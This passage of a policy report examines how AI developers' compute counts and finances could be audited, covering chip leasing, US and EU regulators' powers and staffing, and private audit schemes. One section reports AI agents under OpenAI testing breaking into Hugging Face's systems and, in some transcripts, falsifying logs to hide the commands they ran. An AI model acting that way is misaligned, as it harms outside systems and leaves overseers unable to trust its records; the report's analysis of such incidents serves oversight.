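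Future spending is harder to judge. Amazon and Google have invested or promised $76 billion, about a third of the $224.5 billion that Anthropic must spend with them. Most of the rest will have to come from customers or lenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt a company like his. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third, which is still extremely fast.

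Records of how the chips were used would help settle the argument. If a developer bought 100 million accelerator-hours from an investor and left 60 million idle, the purchase might have served mainly to increase the investor's revenue. If the developer used nearly all the hours to serve paying customers, the demand was probably real. A financial regulator could therefore use the same cloud logs that a safety regulator needs to check a compute count.

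### Who owns the chips?

Some of Anthropic's chips will belong to companies that exist only to buy them and rent them to Anthropic. These companies borrow money for the purchase, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover much of the debt if something goes wrong. The first deal, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and in October 2026 Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

The loans appear in the accounts of the borrower or of a company that controls it. Anthropic records its own obligation as a lease, but only once the chips are available for it to use. Leases it had signed but that had not yet started grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026. That figure is in the notes to the accounts but not on the balance sheet.

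A short lease can keep even more off the balance sheet. In October 2025, Meta set up a joint venture for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta can extend it and has guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. The joint venture's loans don't appear as Meta's debt, yet Meta would bear some of the loss if the data centre became obsolete.

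These arrangements are more open than Enron's partnerships, and accounting rules are now stricter. An outside investor's 3% stake is no longer enough to keep an entity out of a company's accounts. The company must generally include the entity if the company directs the entity's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. Applying that test still takes judgement when one firm manages the chips, another guarantees the debt and a third uses them.

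The ownership structure also makes a developer's compute harder to find. An auditor who traced serial numbers from the chipmaker might find that the chips were sold to a financing company with no engineers or models. To connect those chips to Anthropic, the auditor would need the lease as well as the sales record.

### When public benefit depends on the figures

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its later business arm promised to limit investors' returns and give anything above the limit to the non-profit. Microsoft's limit was reportedly $92 billion. But Microsoft also sold computing to OpenAI, and those payments did not count towards the limit, so a regulator checking the promise would have had to check the price of the computing. If Microsoft had overcharged OpenAI by $1 billion a year, it would have received that money on top of its limited returns, and OpenAI would have taken longer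 to reach the point at which the non-profit got a share.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its limits on investors' returns with ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the change because they oversee charities, and both reviewed it. Delaware's attorney general stated that she did not object, and California's attorney general reached an agreement with the company. Their conditions included that the non-profit keep control of board appointments at the company.

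The non-profit received about 26% of OpenAI, worth roughly $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation of the time, or $5 billion per percentage point. Deciding whether 26% was fair meant estimating the value of control and of profits that might arrive decades later, which is at least as hard as the Facebook valuation that the Tax Court took until 2025 to decide. A shareholding is easier to monitor afterwards than a limit on profit, because it will have a market price once the company lists its shares.

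Other proposals would make the public's share depend on profit again. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became very large compared with the world economy. Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. With a profit of $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion. It would owe nothing if it first moved $300 billion of that profit to an affiliate the promise did not cover, by overpaying the affiliate for computing or undercharging it for the model.

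## Do the agencies have the staff, money and powers?

No public body can currently check every line of Larkfield's page. The American agencies that can demand almost any record have lost many of the people who would read those records, and their job is to protect investors or collect tax. The EU AI Office is responsible for compute counts but is still small. The UK's technical experts can only ask for information. The table roughly rates each body on the five parts of state capacity, with staff and money combined.

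| Body | Legal power to get compute records | Staff and money | Access so far | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Strong, if a company may have broken securities law | Staff down about 15% since early 2025 | Routine for accounts, not for compute | President appoints its leaders |
| PCAOB | Limited to auditors' records | 2026 budget down 9.4% | Auditors' working papers | SEC appoints its board and approves its budget |
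| IRS | Strong, if relevant to tax | Staff down 28% in a year | Tax records, slowly if the company objects | More senior posts open to appointment without competition |
| BIS | Strong under the Defense Production Act | Growing but overloaded | One AI survey, in 2024 | Part of the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | Strong over developers, weak over suppliers | Over 140 staff, about 40 on safety | First formal requests in August 2026 | Part of the European Commission |
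| UK AI Security Institute | None | About 250 staff in 2025 | Model tests by agreement | Needs developers' consent |

### What can American agencies demand?

An SEC investigation often starts with a letter asking for documents, and the company can refuse. To compel an answer, staff need a formal order of investigation. Since March 2025, the commissioners have had to approve each order, which they had previously left to the head of enforcement. Once they have an order, staff can issue subpoenas, legal demands for documents or sworn testimony, to the company or anyone else with relevant records. If the recipient refuses, the SEC must ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

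SEC staff could therefore get the bills for all 70 million accelerator-hours from Bastion without Larkfield's permission. But they would need to be investigating a possible breach of securities law, and giving a safety regulator a false compute count isn't automatically a breach. It could be if Larkfield also told investors that its model was below the American thresholds and that the company therefore had no duties under the laws that set them.

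The PCAOB can demand an audit firm's working papers and fine or ban the firm. It cannot punish Larkfield, and if Larkfield refused to give it documents, it would have to ask the SEC for a subpoena.

An IRS audit usually begins with written requests too. If the company doesn't answer, the IRS can issue a summons to the company or to a third party such as Bastion, but it too needs a court to enforce the summons. Under a 1964 Supreme Court decision, the IRS must show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the records may be relevant, that it doesn't already have them and that it followed its own procedures. A summons for Larkfield's job logs might meet this test if the IRS were checking how the company divided the cost of a training run with a foreign subsidiary, but would not if the IRS only wanted to know whether Larkfield had complied with California's SB 53.

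BIS's survey power under the Defense Production Act is better suited to auditing compute because BIS doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. But the maximum fine is only $10,000, which Larkfield takes in about every 80 seconds. Its executives would probably worry more about the possible year in prison.

### How does the European procedure work?

The AI Office starts with a request for documents or information. The request must state its purpose, what it covers and the deadline, and the developer "shall supply" the information, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Besides the compute count that developers must keep on file, the AI Office can ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include job logs and cloud bills. But Article 91 covers only the developer and its representative, so the AI Office can't use it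 to get Bastion's own records, which would be better evidence.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under a procedural law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as all the access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

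The weights would help with a compute audit, because evaluators could count the parameters themselves. If Larkfield had based its estimate on 400 billion parameters and the model had 600 billion, they would know the estimate was a third too low. But they would need training logs to find out how many tokens the model was trained on, because they couldn't tell that from the weights.

The AI Office may not be able to inspect the data centre where a model was trained. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes inspections of premises and interviews under a separate article on AI systems, the products built on models, but mentions no such power for the models themselves. The right to access a model's hosting infrastructure is part of evaluating the model, so using it to count chips would be hard to justify.

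A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for other breaches, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignored requests, but Mondaq places those figures in an article of the EU AI Act about AI systems.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, although the Commission may show some of them only to outside lawyers and experts. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

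### What has the Commission done with these powers?

In spring 2026, the European Commission still depended on AI developers' goodwill for access to their new models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model.

The Commission used its enforcement powers within weeks of getting them in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but Article 91 has no such exception for developers of general-purpose models.

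One set of requests asked about safety, security and outside testing, and the other about copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq reports that the second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or taken part in informal talks. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the same figure for the two sets combined. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers about safety and security. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety, and the Commission has not named any of them.

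None of these accounts mentions a question about compute. There may have been one, since Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and compute is the main criterion.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. No account of the requests reports that the Commission has yet evaluated a model or fined a developer under these powers. That isn't surprising after four months. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after that law began to apply to them, but none of these cases led to a fine within the first year.

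### Trade secrets, searches and tax secrecy

Developers can argue that a compute audit would expose trade secrets. In the United States, trade secrecy usually restricts what officials may publish more than what they can obtain, and officials who leak trade secrets can be prosecuted. The EU has a similar duty of confidentiality, which explicitly covers source code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page shows.

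Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this duty favours companies. Confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but regulators must show that disclosure is strictly necessary, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming that something is secret. The procedural law of July 2026 partly addresses this objection, because it lets the Commission demand even a model's weights and forbids technical obstacles that would seriously impede an evaluation. A developer could still challenge a request in court as unnecessary, and no court has yet ruled on the limits of these powers.

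Developers also have reason to ask whether agencies can keep their secrets. *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the IRS had not promptly cut off network access for employees it had placed on leave. An agency that wanted a frontier model's training logs would need stricter access controls.

Under the US Constitution, officials would generally need a warrant to inspect Larkfield's data centre if the company refused to let them in. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but AI development probably isn't regulated closely enough to qualify. Officials can get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime, so the requirement would delay them more than stop them. But Larkfield could use the delay to delete logs.

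Tax secrecy could be a bigger obstacle to checking compute. Federal law generally prevents the IRS from sharing what it learns from a company's tax records, even with other agencies. Suppose Larkfield declared 50 million accelerator-hours to BIS, but an IRS auditor checking its deductions saw bills for 70 million. The auditor wouldn't know what Larkfield had told BIS, and generally couldn't send BIS the bills. The law has exceptions, including some for criminal investigations, but none is designed for compute counts. The SEC can share its investigation files with other authorities more easily.

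### Fewer people to check accounts and tax returns

The SEC's staff has fallen by about 15% since early 2025, with larger losses in some units. In 2025 the agency's inspector general examined the programme that reviews company filings. The programme had 299 employees at the start of the year, and 27 of them (9%) soon left through early retirement, according to Radical Compliance's *Report Warns on SEC Disclosure Reviews*. With the same number of filings, each remaining reviewer would have about 10% more work. The SEC division that did not review Enron's last annual report had about 330 people, although more companies were filing reports then.

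The inspector general also found that inconsistent documentation and a lack of guidance could make it harder for new reviewers to learn the job. The SEC's leaders conceded that the cuts could strain the programme and deprive it of valuable experience.

*Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) found that when SEC reviewers unexpectedly had more urgent filings to examine, such as those for share sales and mergers, they wrote worse letters about companies' regular reports. Anthropic's prospectus was this kind of urgent filing. A developer that was already listed might get less attention in a year when several large competitors were going public. However, the study measured the quality of the SEC's questions, not how many false figures the reviewers missed.

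The SEC brought fewer accounting cases in 2025. It created a specialist accounting unit in August 2026, but complex accounting investigations often take years, so it's too early to judge the results. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, about $38 million less than in 2025.

The IRS has lost a larger share of its staff. The *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, counts 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026. After new hiring, the workforce was 28% smaller. About a third of revenue agents, who audit the records of businesses and individuals, had left. If the number of audits stayed the same, each remaining agent would have about 50% more work.

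Much of the new hiring was for other jobs. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the IRS filled 2,287 posts in taxpayer services, 2,238 of them to answer taxpayers' questions by phone. It also moved 1,173 employees from other units to taxpayer services for the 2026 filing season, and more than half of them held senior or specialist grades.

Disputes like the one over Facebook's Irish subsidiary can last longer than most officials stay in one job, so the IRS needs people who can hand over what they know. But 46% of its senior executives left during the same 12 months, and the agency had seven commissioners in 2025. TIGTA warns that filling more senior posts without competition may also affect how independent the IRS appears.

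### BIS wants to grow

According to GAO, BIS's funded posts rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but it had no long-term workforce plan. BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, compared with $235 million in 2026, according to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer. The request would pay for 1,077 posts, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

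In his 2026 testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler said that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to increase enforcement posts from 299 to 669, and those abroad from 25 to 65. BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Avellar and Grunewald expect that even $450 million would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is out of date.

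Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than its 2026 budget. But a few large cases can account for most of such an increase. Three recent settlements that Kessler listed total $383 million.

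Fines would never cover the cost of compute surveys, because the maximum fine is so small. Nearly all the new posts would go to export enforcement. The request includes 38 engineers and technical experts with some of the skills needed to check a compute count, but they would assess export licences and support enforcement cases.

### The AI Office and the safety institutes

In 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In spring 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Hiring seems to have fallen short of the plan. Most people in the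 safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is useful for testing models but doesn't necessarily prepare them to reconstruct a training run from cloud bills.

Transformer found three main reasons for the slow growth. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty in autumn 2025, months after applications closed, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since filled it. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts.

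Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit in spring 2026. The gap is probably smaller than this suggests, since people in other units also supervise these models. But the AI Omnibus has given the office more work, including supervising products that a developer builds on its own model.

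The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. It can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. In spring 2026, the institute was the only government body in Europe that had tested Mythos, even though it had no legal power to demand access.

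The institute's success shows that a government can achieve a lot through expertise and good relations. But a developer can still refuse whichever request it least wants to answer. Larkfield might welcome a safety test that could improve its model but decline to show its job logs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, can't compel developers either.

### Can the cuts be defended?

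SEC Chair Paul Atkins has defended lower spending as fiscal discipline, and IRS leaders say technology can do some of the work of the people who left. Larger agencies aren't always more effective. BIS collected 20 times as much in penalties in 2025 as in 2024, before most of the hiring it now wants, so priorities matter as well as staff numbers. Earlier regulators also missed frauds for reasons that more staff would not have fixed. BaFin, for example, filed a complaint against the journalists investigating Wirecard.

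Cutting the budgets of the SEC and the PCAOB saves taxpayers little or nothing, because fees on securities trades offset the SEC's budget and the PCAOB gets its money from the companies and brokers whose auditors it oversees. At the IRS, cuts could easily cost more than they save. If weaker staffing led the agency to recover 1% less of the $28.9 billion it claims from Microsoft, the government would lose $289 million, enough to pay for about 1,400 employees for a year at $200,000 each.

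The IRS has lost many of the people who run its systems, which weakens the case that it has the technology for such audits. Its information technology department lost 29% of its staff through departures, or 42% counting employees reassigned elsewhere. GAO found that the IRS's controls over its own accounts were still effective overall after the agency's workforce had shrunk by about a quarter, but that is weak evidence that it can still audit a multinational.

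The SEC's filing reviewers are sceptical too. Only 22% of those surveyed by the inspector general in 2025 thought automation could work well. However, they have an interest in expressing doubt, and AI systems have improved since then. Software could already compare 70 million hours on a cloud bill with 50 million in a safety filing almost instantly, but only if one agency had both documents.

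## Can private auditors do the work for the state?

A private auditor could have both documents. Larkfield could sign a contract to give an auditor its cloud bills, job logs and safety filing on the same day. Tax secrecy would not prevent this, because the company would be sharing its own records. But Larkfield would also choose the auditor and could replace it the next year.

Several American states, the White House and the developers are now setting up private audits. Most of these audits focus on how models behave and whether companies follow their safety procedures. The audits cover compute counts only indirectly and financial accounts hardly at all.

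### State laws and a federal bill

Illinois has the firmest requirement. Under SB 315, frontier developers must have an independent third-party audit every year from 2028, and the law sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. This summary comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill. The developer arranges the audit, which covers its compliance with a law about catastrophic risk.

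A thorough auditor might ask for a compute count, since compute helps determine which developers the law covers. But, as with California's SB 53, a developer that left enough compute out of its count could conclude that the law did not apply to it and never hire an auditor.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organisations, the law's name for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. In Virginia, a legislative commission is still studying how the state might license auditors.

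A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require audits of frontier developers nationwide. Its terms could still change.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

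The administration met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and its committee meets by 31 January, the committee will have at most a month of the auditor's work to draw on.

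Each company hires its own auditor. The commitments cover matters such as whether models enter computer systems unexpectedly, but not compute counts or financial accounts. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, and that change would be a chance to add compute counts and accounts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

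Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down and let outside evaluators work inside their companies to confirm it. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Training compute is one of the more obvious things to measure when checking whether a company has slowed down, so these evaluators might have more reason than any other private auditor to check a compute count.

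Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than the PCAOB's entire 2026 budget. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Evaluators will be able to watch models during training and talk to employees. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

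Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for such evaluators to be independent. One was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.

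Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. It sells services built on Anthropic's model Claude through a joint business group involving about 30,000 of its staff, and Anthropic calls itself one of Accenture's "select strategic partners". Under SEC rules, an accounting firm with such a relationship generally couldn't audit Anthropic's accounts. Accenture's size wouldn't guarantee its independence, even if the firm could withstand losing Anthropic's business. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who worked on the account still had a lot to lose.

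Anthropic is also giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will fund the work itself and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised outside evaluators similar access.

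### An industry body or accredited inspectors

Developers could instead pay an industry body to audit them all. The obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The SEC oversees it and approves its rules. An AI version could require every member to submit its compute count in the same format, and could send its own staff to check members' logs.

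FINRA also shows why an auditor's remit matters. Its examiners regularly visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed his fraud, one of the largest in history, partly because it was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA did not regulate. An AI body with powers over safety testing alone could similarly miss a false compute count for years, even while working in the developer's offices.

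For exported chips, BIS could accredit private inspectors to visit data centres, check serial numbers and perhaps collect usage records. These inspectors would come closest to measuring compute, because they would start with the hardware itself. They would not inspect chips that an American developer uses in the United States unless another law provided for it.

The last two rows of the table describe possible designs, not existing schemes.

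| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Role of the state | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Presumably the developer | Requires the audit and sets rules for it | Compliance with the safety law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever wants an audit | Whoever wants an audit | Registers auditors and helps write standards | Depends on the standards |
| White House Accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Meets companies to discuss progress | Model safety |
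| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture | None | Model safety and company commitments |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | None | Model safety and company commitments |
| FINRA-style body | The body itself | All members, through fees | Approves the rules and oversees the body | Could include compute |
| Accredited export inspectors | BIS or the chip owner | Chip owner, directly or through a pool | Accredits inspectors | Location and perhaps use of chips |

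### What happens when companies pay their auditors?

Financial auditing is the most developed version of this system. The company pays, professional standards are detailed, and since 2002 a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has inspected the auditors. Even so, its staff found that in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor had signed an opinion on the company's accounts or controls without enough evidence to support it. That was down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

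These figures overstate the problem across all audits, because the PCAOB often picks audits that look risky. An auditor who gathers too little evidence can also still reach the right answer. But after two decades of public inspection, one in five of the inspected audits at the best-equipped firms falls short, so a new profession checking compute counts with no inspector will probably do worse.

The best evidence on how to improve such audits comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid private firms to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

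- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a developer would also want its reported compute to be.

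Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited responded by cutting emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI developers?

The conflict of interest is the same, and nothing about the fix is specific to pollution. A regulator could collect an equal fee from each developer, assign auditors itself and have a second firm redo some of the work. If the second firm rechecked one report in five at random, an auditor who signed a false report every year for five years would have about a 67% chance of being rechecked at least once. With only half a dozen frontier developers, the regulator could afford to recheck every report.

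Having so few developers also makes random assignment harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could measure smoke from any of them. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer and one of them sells Claude to its clients, there are few auditors to choose from. Developers would also object to being randomly assigned an auditor who had just audited a rival and knew its secrets. Longer assignments and strict confidentiality rules would help, but an auditor who stays for years is more likely to become friendly with the staff.

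Back-checks of training runs are harder too. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and take another reading. Once a training run has ended, a second auditor can only reread the same logs, rerun parts of the training or ask the cloud provider for its bills. If the developer had deleted logs, both auditors could arrive at the same wrong total.

The trial tested the reforms mostly as a package, so it can't show, for example, how well random assignment would work without the back-checks. It also relied on a regulator that could punish polluting plants, which gave the plants a reason to care what auditors reported. The results are good evidence for changing who picks and pays the auditor, but weaker evidence that the same package would cut false compute counts by close to 80%.

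### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). OpenAI still invited outside investigators.

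METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its work at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days there over three visits. They had seven questions to answer, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its earlier security incidents and its plans to fix the problem. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

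OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in its report. But METR's private report quoted over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

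The investigation had strengths. The first visit began 16 days after the attack ended, faster than any agency described so far has managed. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice after the team raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI also shared more than a thousand full transcripts of what the agents did. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read that many.

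METR depends on good relationships with developers, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. METR acknowledges in the report that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about being invited back.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did by making the log show a different command from the one it ran. The disguises were small in scale. But developers increasingly let AI agents start and manage computing jobs, so an auditor can no longer assume that the logs are accurate just because the managers are honest.

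### How much assurance does an audit give?

METR had six days, which could not justify as much confidence as a year-long audit with full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has examined and how much it has taken on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about training and compute | What the audit can find |
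|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Company statements about training | Some honest errors |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Records of how compute was allocated, samples of training logs | More errors, but probably not fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and full compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of where records came from | Subtle errors and some deception |
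| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's hardware and how it uses it | Active attempts to deceive |

At the first level, Larkfield could simply state that its compute count was correct. At the second, an auditor with the allocation records would probably notice if an engineer had forgotten to count 20 million hours. If Larkfield had deleted those records on purpose, auditors would need a third- or fourth-level audit to have a good chance of finding out.

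Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that first-level audits were already achievable and that second-level audits could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. An auditor hired under the White House Accord in December could therefore probably complete only a first-level audit in time for a board meeting in early 2027.

The proposal is mainly about safety and security, not accounts, but it gives compute more weight than the new laws do. It uses a training compute figure as an example of a claim to verify, and it lists computing hardware as one of three things an auditor must understand, along with the models and how the company is run. A company that can't account for all its compute may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run. An auditor who examined only the flagship model would miss this, and could correctly report no problems with that model while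 another part of the company trained a riskier one.

These assurance levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many false claims each would catch. Financial auditors already aim for "reasonable assurance", but PCAOB inspectors often find that auditors signed off without enough evidence for it. If an auditor claimed a high level of assurance, someone would still need to check that the auditor had done the work.

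### Can an auditor make up for poor access?

Developers resist giving auditors deep access. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power could replace that access in three audits of AI models. They trained small AI systems as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of examples it had and how much of the model's internal workings it could see.

What helped the auditor depended on the task. In one task, the auditor had to estimate whether a simple model treated two groups differently. More examples and a larger auditor helped a lot, but seeing inside the model helped little. That makes sense because the difference shows up in the model's answers, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them.

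Another auditor had to detect when a dishonest developer, given one question, reported the model's answer to a different one. When the auditor saw only the final yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however many examples it had. It improved only when it could see more of how the model reached each answer.

In the last task, the auditor had to tell when large language models were lying. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

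| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, no access to the model's internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 examples, access to one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 examples, access to one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to more layers added almost nothing on average. These scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. On new kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and more data sometimes lowered the score.

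Two of the tasks used very small models, and none involved checking a company's records. Still, the cheating test has a rough parallel in compute accounting. An auditor who could see only Larkfield's reported total would learn little from studying it for longer or comparing it with many other totals. The auditor would need to see how Larkfield calculated it. If the auditor had the job logs, it could check more of them by adding staff and computing power. So a regulator negotiating an audit should probably insist on access to the underlying records before bargaining over anything else.

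### Are private auditors worth using anyway?

The case for private auditors is mainly practical. METR reached OpenAI's offices within weeks, while government hiring rules can keep a senior technical post empty for months. Private firms can offer salaries closer to what developers pay. They can also work for several companies and so learn what normal records look like. Donors seem willing to fund this work, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

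Some of these advantages depend on the developer's consent. METR was fast because OpenAI gave it access, and Larkfield probably wouldn't give access to an auditor looking for 20 million missing hours. A law can require access, as Illinois's does for its audits, but the state would still need to know which companies should be audited.

Auditors who work inside a developer may lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor who now runs a consultancy, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors to make friends with people they may have to criticise. But he also thinks they need access to people more than documents, so keeping them out of the building isn't a good answer. Regular rotation, which the law already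 requires for lead partners in financial audits, is a partial solution.

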